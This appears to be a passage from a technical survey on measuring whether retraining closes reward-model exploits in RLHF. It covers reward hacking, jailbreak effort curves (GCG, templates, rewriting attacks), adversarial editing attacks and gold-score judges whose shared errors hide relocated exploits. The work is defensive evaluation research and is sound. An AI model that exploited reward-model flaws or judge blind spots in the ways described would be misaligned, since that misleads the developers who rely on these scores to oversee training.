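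In other ways, training a policy with RLHF is easier to control. A Go attacker can adopt any strategy that wins, while an ordinary policy is often penalized, through a KL term, for moving away from its starting point. The developer also decides when to stop training the policy. The Go results therefore apply most directly to attackers trained deliberately to find exploits, as in Adv-RM, or to reward models published for others to use.

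More search also makes KataGo harder to attack. Raising its visits from 4,096 to 65,536 cut the strongest ring attacker's win rate against the May 2024 network from 75% to 56%. A standard reward model scores in a single pass, so it can't search further. The closest comparison is KataGo with a single visit, where Tseng and colleagues could always find an attack.

The ratio of attack compute to defense compute may carry over too. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining the Go program took 282, a ratio of 18 to one. For Adv-RM the ratio is about six to one. Defending against any fixed attack takes little compute by comparison, so Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Building that collection would require ways to find varied attacks with less compute.

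There is some evidence from language models that fresh attacks still work after a repair. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an attacker that searched for exploits in scoring rubrics, then attacked each repaired rubric again. It found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). The repairs still helped, raising the share of these tasks on which an honest answer came out ahead from 0.1% to 33%. Rubrics are written criteria, so repairing one is quite different from retraining a neural network. But in a clinical-counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a policy also exploited a retrained preference reward model, mostly through different behaviours.

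### Why a fresh policy can miss a known flaw

An ordinary policy can fail to exploit a reward model that still has obvious flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judge models that decide whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. Some of these judges accept degenerate answers, such as a single opening brace. The researchers predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

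$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times q.$$

$N$ is the number of answers sampled per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain a given pattern, and $q$ is the probability that the judge accepts such an answer. Exposure is thus the expected number of times per step that training rewards the pattern. For a reward model, which gives scores rather than verdicts, the nearest equivalent of $q$ would be the chance that an answer with the pattern outscores the policy's other answers to the prompt.

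Lyu and colleagues added 14 such patterns to the starting policies' fine-tuning data in different amounts. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. Changing the starting policy could therefore change which flaw training found, even with the same judge. In four further runs, the researchers imitated a patch by automatically rejecting one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three.

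Policies without the added patterns found no exploits in 300 steps. One of them trained against a judge that accepted a single brace as an answer on 63% of problems, but only five of the policy's 76,800 answers contained any of the 14 patterns. The policy therefore almost never produced the answers that would have revealed the judge's flaws.

The earlier gibberish example has the same problem. If a policy inserts gibberish once in a thousand answers and samples 256 answers per step, the exposure is at most 0.26, while the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92. That threshold depends on the set-up, but it suggests that a short training run could easily miss the gibberish, even though the ideal policy would insert it in 29% of its answers.

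Stopping at the first exploit can also miss others. In six additional runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns to the starting policy. In three of them, one pattern spread first, but the other had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers contain the same exploit, another has an advantage if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it.

Developers could use the same technique to test a retrained reward model. They could add a few responses that copy the prompt, paraphrase it or contain gibberish to a policy's fine-tuning data, then train copies of that policy against the old and retrained reward models. If an exploit becomes more common under the old model but disappears under the retrained one, it is unlikely to have failed only because the policy never tried it. Developers would still need to train policies without added exploits, for longer and from several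 starting points, to look for reward-model mistakes that nobody has suspected.

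## How much effort an attacker needs

A fresh attacker that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget. Developers can check this by measuring attacker $A$'s success rate $R_A(B)$ at many search budgets $B$ instead of one. From the resulting curve they can read the smallest budget at which the attacker reaches a chosen success rate $\tau$:

$$B_\tau = \min\{B : R_A(B) \ge \tau\}.$$

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) plots such curves for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to comply with harmful requests. It sets $\tau$ to 50% and treats $B_\tau$ as infinite if an attack never reaches that threshold. This is generous to the model, since the experiment shows only that $B_\tau$ exceeds the largest budget tested. For a reward model, a useful $\tau$ is probably far below 50%, because reinforcement learning amplifies exploits that a policy finds only occasionally.

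### Three curves that agree at a small budget

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models that classify text and found that success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute. The curves they fitted are equivalent to

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \left(\frac{B}{B_{50}}\right)^{a},$$

where $B_{50}$ is the budget for 50% success and $a$ sets how steeply success rises. The table uses this formula for an invented reward model and two retrained versions of it. A third retrained version has a ceiling, so its success rate stops rising at 6%.

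| Reward model | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries | Queries for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 100 |
| Shifted curve | 0.5% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% | 1,900 |
| Flatter curve | 1.6% | 5% | 14% | 34% | 62% | 36,100 |
| Ceiling | 2% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% | Never |

A developer who tested only with 100 queries would report the same fall from 50% to 5% for all three.

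On the shifted curve, the attacker needs 19 times as many queries as before to reach any given success rate. The curve would shift this way if retraining left the exploits in place and made them harder to find, or if it removed them and the attacker switched to another family that was 19 times as rare. The developer has to read the exploits to tell which happened.

The flatter curve has $a = 0.5$ instead of 1, so the attacker needs 100 times the budget, instead of ten times, to raise the odds of success tenfold. A curve can flatten when retraining makes exploits slightly rarer on some prompts and much rarer on others, because the attacker then succeeds on the easier prompts early and on the rest much later. This pattern supports a claim of partial closure, limited to the harder prompts and to realistic budgets. At 10 queries, however, this reward model is easier to exploit than the one with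 the shifted curve, so which is safer depends on the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar crossing between a chat model and a version trained for safety. When another language model attacked them by repeatedly rewriting the prompt, the original was safer at low compute and the safety-trained version was safer at high compute.

If an attack's success rate levels off, that is the best evidence for closure that a curve can provide, but the limit may come from the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised jailbreaks against a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on the larger Qwen3-8B, where success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. They did not attack Qwen3-8B directly, but the prompt-rewriting attack succeeded 98% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family. The 15% ceiling therefore probably reflects the limits of the transferred jailbreaks more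 than Qwen3-8B's robustness.

A ceiling can also be a long flat stretch, if the remaining exploits are too rare for even the largest search to find.

### Units of effort

Queries are a natural unit of effort when the attacker can only submit answers and read their scores. Query counts work well for comparing one attack before and after retraining, but badly for comparing different attacks. The gradient-based attack GCG tests 128 candidate prompts at each step, whereas an attack that fills in a ready-made template tests one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran both against a base model, both succeeded every time within ten steps, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate. Counting optimisation steps has the same weakness, and counting edits has a different one, because adding a comma and replacing a key word each count as one edit.

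Compute puts different attacks on a common scale, but it also rises with the size of the model under attack. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase came from running a larger model rather than from a harder search. Developers usually keep a reward model the same size when they retrain it, which avoids this problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues also note that counting arithmetic operations ignores practical limits such as memory speed and waiting time.

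Measuring effort in money accounts for some of those limits, although prices change. Even when prices are stable, the average cost per exploit can be misleading. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, but notes that many of the successes may be minor variants of one another and that a real attacker may need only one. Suppose a tester spends \$900 finding an exploit and \$100 producing 99 variants of it. The average is \$10 per exploit, but an attacker starting from nothing would have to spend about \$900.

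Human time suits exploits that only people can find or recognise, but it depends heavily on the testers' skill and tools.

For an ordinary policy, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, suggests a KL budget, the largest KL distance at which the gold score still meets a target. This shows what KL penalty would keep the policy safe, but it is a poor measure of search effort. If an exploit makes up a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers and a share $q$ of the trained policy's, the KL distance is at least

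$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

A policy that begins with the exploit in one answer per thousand must move a KL distance of at least 2.8 nats to reach $q = 0.5$. If it begins with the exploit in one answer per million, it must move at least 6.2 nats. The rarer exploit takes 1,000 times as many samples to find, but the required KL distance little more than doubles.

### Step counts for reward models

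In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the editing attacks still often succeeded after adversarial training, but they took longer. The table shows the average number of search steps against several 3-billion-parameter reward models, all of which started from the same language model.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|---|
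| No adversarial training | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 |
| HotFlip, medium strength | 226 | 258 | 76.2 |
| Combined, medium strength | 276 | 272 | 83.1 |
| HotFlip, high strength | 403 | 382 | 140 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (26 million comparisons, no known adversarial training) | 347 | 308 | 180 |

Combined training nearly tripled the average number of steps HotFlip needed, from 93.8 to 272, but raised the average for the masked-language-model attack only from 48.6 to 83.1. An attacker who can choose between them would use the masked-language-model attack both before and after retraining, and would need 1.7 times as many steps afterwards. An attacker who used HotFlip before retraining and switched afterwards would need slightly fewer steps than before (83.1 against 93.8). Switching is easy because the masked-language-model attack doesn't need access to the reward model's weights.

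In the bottom row, Skywork's reward model was harder to attack on all three measures than the model with combined training, apparently because it was trained on a huge amount of ordinary data. An increase in attack effort therefore may not be due to adversarial examples. The comparison is loose because an accurate reward model may start with a wider gap between the scores of good and bad answers, so the attacker has to change the scores more. A wider starting gap could also explain part of the increase after adversarial training. A developer can check this by recording the starting gap and how much each step narrows it.

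### Searches that hit the limit

The averages for HotFlip understate how hard the attack became. Tamber and colleagues stopped each search after 512 steps and recorded every failure as 512. A search that would have needed 600 steps therefore counts the same as one that would have needed 60,000 or would never have succeeded. This makes the recorded average a lower bound on what an attacker without a limit would need. (One table caption describes the averages as covering successful attacks only, which contradicts the paper's account of its method. They would still be too low in that case, because they would leave out the hardest searches.)

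Based on the success rates, about 106 of the 300 HotFlip searches against the reward model with combined training failed by reaching the 512-step limit, and these failures account for two-thirds of the average of 272 steps. The successful searches averaged about 141 steps, compared with about 73 before adversarial training. Only nine of the masked-language-model attack's searches reached the limit, so nearly all the searches behind its average of 83.1 steps succeeded.

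The median number of steps is more reliable when more than half of the searches succeed. After combined training, HotFlip's median is below the 512-step limit, so raising the limit would not change it. After high-strength HotFlip training, only 42% of HotFlip searches succeed, so the median is above 512 steps but its exact value is unknown.

Survival curves, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, handle unfinished searches without inventing an end point. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies them to the number of strategies an attacker must try before an AI agent assists with a harmful task. Let $n_k$ be the number of searches still running when budget $k$ is reached, and $d_k$ the number that first succeed at that budget. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that have not succeeded by budget $B$ is

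$$\hat S(B) = \prod_{k \le B}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right),$$

and $1-\hat S(B)$ estimates the success curve.

If every search has the same limit, the survival estimate equals the ordinary success rate at each budget. It is useful when searches stop at different points. Suppose a developer starts ten searches and four succeed within 100 queries. The developer then abandons three of the other six to save money, and one of the remaining three succeeds before 500 queries. The success rate is 50% if the abandoned searches count as failures and 71% if they are left out. The survival estimate is $1 - 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 60\%$. This estimate assumes that the abandoned searches were no harder than the ones that continued. If the developer abandoned the least promising ones, 60% is too high.

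### How a small budget exaggerates the benefit

In an appendix, Tamber and colleagues show how much the search limit can affect a conclusion. They attacked search-engine retrievers with simple edits under two limits. The smaller search scored 64 variants per step for up to 128 steps. The larger one scored 256 per step for up to 512 steps, so it could examine 16 times as many variants.

| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
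|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained on rudimentary edits, high strength | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training seems to prevent 87% of successful attacks with the smaller search, but 22% with the larger one. Even the larger search probably understates what a persistent attacker could do.

In the table, the larger search did slightly better against the trained retriever than the smaller search did against the untrained one. To succeed around 75% of the time, an attacker therefore needed somewhat less than 16 times as much search after training. Training helped, but the result looks more like the shifted curve than a ceiling. Tamber and colleagues made this comparison only for retrievers, so the factor may differ for reward models.

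### Human time before and after retraining

An early experiment measured effort in minutes of human work. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets injured. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier scored as safe, and the researchers added these failures to its training data. Over three rounds, they used examples written by hand, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites made with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

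The researchers calculated the average time per failure by dividing the total time spent by the number of failures found:

| Contractors' method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but using the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool took 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes for a contractor without it on the original.

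Ziegler and colleagues also tested earlier versions of the classifier on the examples that fooled the final one. Most of these examples fooled the earlier versions too, so the contractors had mainly moved to gaps that already existed, which a rise in search time alone could not have shown.

The failures that contractors found after retraining also seemed less severe to one researcher, who rated ten per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. But researchers who used the tool themselves found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The 26 minutes is therefore how long contractors took to find their usual, often borderline failures, and is weak evidence of how long it takes to find a serious one.

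### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues compared the effort required for attack and defence across models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their tasks included spam detection and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two conversations, which is close to what a reward model does. In each round of adversarial training, they used GCG to attack 200 examples by adding ten tokens to the end of the text, then trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

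More attack compute still raised the success rate, so the researchers calculated how much an attacker needed to keep it at 2%. For spam detection, they plotted this against the compute used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs.

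The slope does not show whether the attacker or the defender needs more effort in absolute terms, and larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking large enough models could eventually take more effort than defending them, but this is an extrapolation that depends on the attack staying similar. Training against GCG also protected against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. Larger models kept most of their protection when the extra tokens came 90% of the way through the text, but no size was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

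In October 2026, Canale reanalysed these data to estimate how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on ordinary examples within two points of its original level. The compute needed grew roughly as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more compute to reach the same robustness, but it suggests that this compute is a shrinking share of total training compute. The estimate uses the same attack for training and testing, and the training recipe changed with model size, so it does not show that the share needed for broad protection also shrinks.

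### Is a higher cost enough?

Computer security engineers have long rated a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and considered it secure if that effort exceeds what a realistic attacker can manage. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for the same standard in language models. On this view, a developer does not have to remove every exploit from a reward model, as long as finding the remaining ones takes more effort than they are worth to an attacker.

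The argument is stronger for reward models than for chat models, because the developer often decides how many attempts the attacker gets. In the reinforcement learning runs by Tamber and colleagues, the policy produced 512 answers per training step for about 640 steps, or roughly 330,000 answers. If an exploit takes many times that many answers to find, the policy will probably finish training without finding it. The longer stable training that Bukharin and colleagues achieved with Adv-RM would then be as good as closing the gap, provided the run ended before the policy deteriorated.

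To make this case, the developer has to compare how much searching the attack does with how much the policy does. A single editing attack by Tamber and colleagues could score up to 131,000 variants of one answer, while their policies produced four answers per prompt at each step. Even before adversarial training, the masked-language-model attack scored about 12,000 variants per success on average. An ordinary policy would be unlikely to find such an exploit by searching this extensively on each prompt, so increasing the amount of search required may do little for the training run.

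A policy that learns an exploit on one prompt can use it on others, so the relevant effort is what it takes to discover an exploit family once. Training fresh policies measures this better than editing attacks does.

A margin that is adequate now can also disappear. In the invented example, the shifted curve made every exploit take 19 times as much effort. If the next training run samples ten times as many answers and its starting policy produces the exploit twice as often, the margin is gone, even though nobody has improved the attack. Better tools also reduce the margin, as they did for Ziegler's contractors. Attackers may also need far less compute than the defender, as in Go.

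The most serious objection is that retraining may increase the effort needed for one family of attacks while reducing it for another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version trained by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. Compute is in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the success rates are for attacks limited to ten queries.

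| Attack | Compute for 50%, original | Compute for 50%, safety-trained | Success, original | Success, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | Never reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

After safety training, both ordinary-language attacks needed more compute, but GCG became more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training prompts, which did not resemble GCG's strings of tokens. With the template attack, the compute needed for 50% success against the safety-trained model differed about fivefold between categories of harm. For cybercrime, attackers gained more success per unit of compute than against the original model.

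The template attack remained the easiest throughout, and the effort it required rose by only 16%. An attacker who can choose any method needs only enough effort for the easiest one, so making one exploit family much harder to use may provide little protection. This matters most for a published reward model, where one person can find an exploit and everyone else can reuse it with almost no effort. The comparison used chat models, so a developer would have to repeat it on a retrained reward model.

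## Gold scores as a stand-in for true quality

Every attack success rate and effort curve depends on how bad answers are identified. Human judgement would be the natural basis, but tracking quality through a whole training run takes a very large number of comparisons. Most experiments therefore take their gold scores from a larger model, which also makes mistakes. If retraining moves the gap to answers that the gold model also overrates, the gap will appear to have closed.

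### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton defined true quality as the score given by a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then trained a policy against each small model, without a KL penalty, and recorded how the scores from both the small and the large model changed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

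The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL distance, and $R(d)$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink as $d$ grows. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

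One value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the lower $\beta$ as greater robustness, so $\beta$ can summarize how exploitable a reward model is. But comparisons have to use the same optimization method, because picking the best of $n$ sampled answers follows a different formula and uses far less KL distance than reinforcement learning. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance.

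### Higher scores from equally exploitable reward models

The same curve predicts what repeated retraining might achieve. Suppose a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then covers $d/k$, and the total gain is

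$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, a single round gains about 7.7, while four rounds of length 2.5 gain about 9.1 in total. The benefit is larger when a single round would have gone past its peak. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 20$, a single round gains only 2.0, while four rounds gain 10.3 in total.

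None of the reward models in this calculation is less exploitable than the first. The extra gain comes from replacing each one before the policy has moved far enough to exploit it badly. If the developer went back to the original policy and trained it over the full distance against the fourth reward model, the policy would again gain 7.7, assuming that model treats the original policy's answers as the first one did.

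Another developer might improve the reward model itself, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.04. A single run over the full distance would then gain 9.1. Both developers would report the same final gold score, and only restarting the policy would distinguish them, giving 7.7 for the first developer and 9.1 for the second. A gold score that rises from round to round is therefore weak evidence of closure. To show closure, the curve itself has to improve for a policy that starts from the same point and trains in the same way.

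The formula's $\beta d \log k$ term grows without bound as the rounds get shorter, which is impossible, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance. They left the two assumptions behind the formula for others to test.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds instead of extrapolating their results. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model (160 million in some runs) on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they used both reward models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

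They also varied what each round inherited from earlier ones:

- The reward model's training data held only the latest comparisons, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or every comparison so far.
- The policy's reward came from the latest reward model, from the average or minimum score of all the reward models so far, or from a single model with their averaged weights.
- The policy started from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights.

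Keeping every comparison and restarting from the original policy worked best. The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL distance. The formula for $k$ rounds leaves out this improvement in the curve. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, restarted policies kept a positive gold score at such distances, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

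Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from weights between the old and new ones helped on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs still did not recover.

Some of the reward models' improvement may come from the amount of data rather than its focus on the policy's newest answers. With every comparison kept, the fourth reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that more data reduced overoptimisation, and that in their set-up reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

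The runs that kept the amount of data constant suggest that the newer answers help too. These runs also avoided the collapse at high KL distances, although their gold scores were lower than those of the runs that used all the data. The runs that used only the latest comparisons and restarted from the original policy had just four seeds.

An experiment with human labels supports the same conclusion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, compares two training runs with equal amounts of data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of an early model's answers. The other learned from an even mixture of such comparisons and comparisons of later models' answers, including answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The newer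 comparisons therefore improved the policy without adding to the amount of data, but the experiment did not measure how exploitable either reward model was.

### Averages and distributions

An average can hide a few badly overrated answers, which matter most because training amplifies them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two scores. They rescaled each set to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. This discrepancy grew again at high KL distances in all four rounds, even while the gap between the averages was narrowing.

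A small discrepancy is weaker evidence than a large one, because the measure compares the overall distributions of scores rather than the scores for each answer. Suppose the reward model gives 5 to a bad answer and 1 to a good one, and the gold model does the reverse. Both distributions contain one 1 and one 5, so they are identical even though the models disagree completely. Low discrepancy also didn't correspond to the best training data. Reward models trained on only the latest comparisons had consistently low discrepancy in the final round, but their policies had lower gold scores than the policies of reward models trained on all the data.

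Both measures compare the small reward models with the gold model that labelled their training data. By both measures, the reward models came to agree with the gold model over a wider range of answers. This agreement is good evidence that the gaps were closed, but only to the extent that the gold model is right.

### Mistakes in the gold score

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gold model scores a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small reward model chose among 10 sampled answers, it picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. When it chose among 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that let in water and damage vehicles, which has a gold score of 0.55. An experiment that defines the gold score as true quality would count this change from the right answer to the wrong one as an improvement.

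Bukharin and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can matter. They asked human annotators and two language models to judge Adv-RM's attacks on three published reward models. The table shows the percentage of attacks each judge confirmed.

| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
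| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Llama 405B and the human judges almost agree about the attacks on the Skywork and 340-billion-parameter models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, whose weakness was gibberish in the middle of long answers, Llama 405B confirmed less than a third as many attacks as people did. The human figures come from only 50 pairs per method and have standard errors of about five points, but the 59-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

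Bukharin and colleagues note that adversarial answers may fool the judges as well. Llama 405B may have missed the gibberish, or shared a weakness with a reward model from the same Llama family. The procedure may also explain part of the difference, because the researchers showed each pair to the language models in both orders and required the same preference both times. A judge that often favours whichever answer comes first would therefore confirm few attacks. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

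In either case, a developer who relied on Llama 405B could think retraining had closed a gap when it had only moved it. Suppose retraining eliminated an exploit like prompt copying, and the attacker switched to inserting gibberish. If the success rates matched those for the Skywork and 70-billion-parameter models, they would fall from 100% to 83% as judged by people, but from 99% to 24% as judged by Llama 405B.

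Choosing the judge that confirms more attacks would not solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of the attacks on Skywork's model by TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, while human annotators confirmed 20% and Llama 405B confirmed 2%. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed too many of one attacker's attacks and Llama 405B too few of another's, so the size and direction of a judge's error depend on the exploit.

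### How shared mistakes hide relocation

Random errors in a gold score tend to average out over many answers, but errors shared with the reward model do not, because training selects for them. Comparing the two scores cannot reveal these shared errors, as Afrin and Shihab proved for groups of judges. When developers retrain the reward model on exploits that receive low gold scores, they correct only the errors that the two models do not share. The policy then shifts to exploiting the shared errors, and the gap between the two scores shrinks.

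A variant of the earlier copied-prompts example shows how much gold scores can differ from true quality. In this variant, invented citations replace the gibberish, still scoring 4 and appearing in one in a thousand answers. The gold model also gives these answers 4, although their true quality is 0. It correctly gives copied prompts 0 and ordinary answers 1. Retraining lowers the reward model's score for copied prompts from 5 to 0, and $\beta$, here the coefficient of the KL penalty, is still 0.5. The table shows the average scores of the ideal policy's answers.

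| | Starting policy | Ideal policy before retraining | Ideal policy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Gold score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Retraining raises true quality from 0.2 to 0.7, but the policy's answers are still worse on average than before any reinforcement learning, and 29% of them contain invented citations. The gold score greatly exaggerates the benefit. After retraining, it is almost double the starting policy's score, and the reward model and the gold model agree exactly, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the gap is closed and that reinforcement learning now works.

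Reward models are more likely to share such errors when they are built on the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, five from each of five pretrained language models that differed only in their random seed. They used one reward model to choose the best of several answers and scored its choices with the others. Reward models built on the same pretrained model as the first scored these answers clearly higher than those built on a different one. The difference persisted in larger models. A gold model built on the same pretrained model would therefore have understated the overoptimisation.

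Preference data does not erase a base model's influence either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same broad difference when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. These results show that two reward models with the same base can share a preference that nobody put in the comparisons, although the differences found were in values, not exploits.

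The synthetic experiments with Adv-RM could have this problem. Their gold model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Adv-RM could get to score gibberish highly. The smaller reward models and the policy also came from the Llama 3.1 family. If the small models still overrated the same kind of gibberish after retraining, the gold score might not have revealed it. There is no evidence that this happened, and the experiments with human preference data also used DeepSeek-R1, from another developer, as a judge.

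### Separately trained test models

A developer can make the gold score more independent by training it on different data. The Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half, trained reward models of seven sizes (13 million to 52 billion parameters) on each half, and used the second set only to test policies trained against the first. The two scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the test models giving the lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

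This design detects mistakes that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on. It misses mistakes that come from the annotators or the base model, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the two sets of reward models may fail together. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the test may understate reward hacking because all the base models had the same pretraining data. Their large evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it tested, so they added a judge that was not.

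If a developer trains the test model on the same labelled exploits used to retrain the reward model, any labelling mistakes will affect both. The test model should therefore start from a different base model, use labels from different annotators and exclude those exploits from its training data.

A narrower gap can also mean that the policy has learned less. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that guards against this in training with rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy on unfamiliar prompts. The protocol also tracks the reward on ordinary training prompts, to check that a fix hasn't merely slowed training.

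### Judge panels

Recent measurements suggest that using several judges does little to reduce shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size used earlier for test prompts, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

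The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

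The errors of more capable judges can be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different providers made little difference among frontier models. It helped somewhat in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, where the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

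When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier models, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only the three frontier models from different providers. A developer might therefore use the frontier models for the score and the small ones to find disagreements for people to check.

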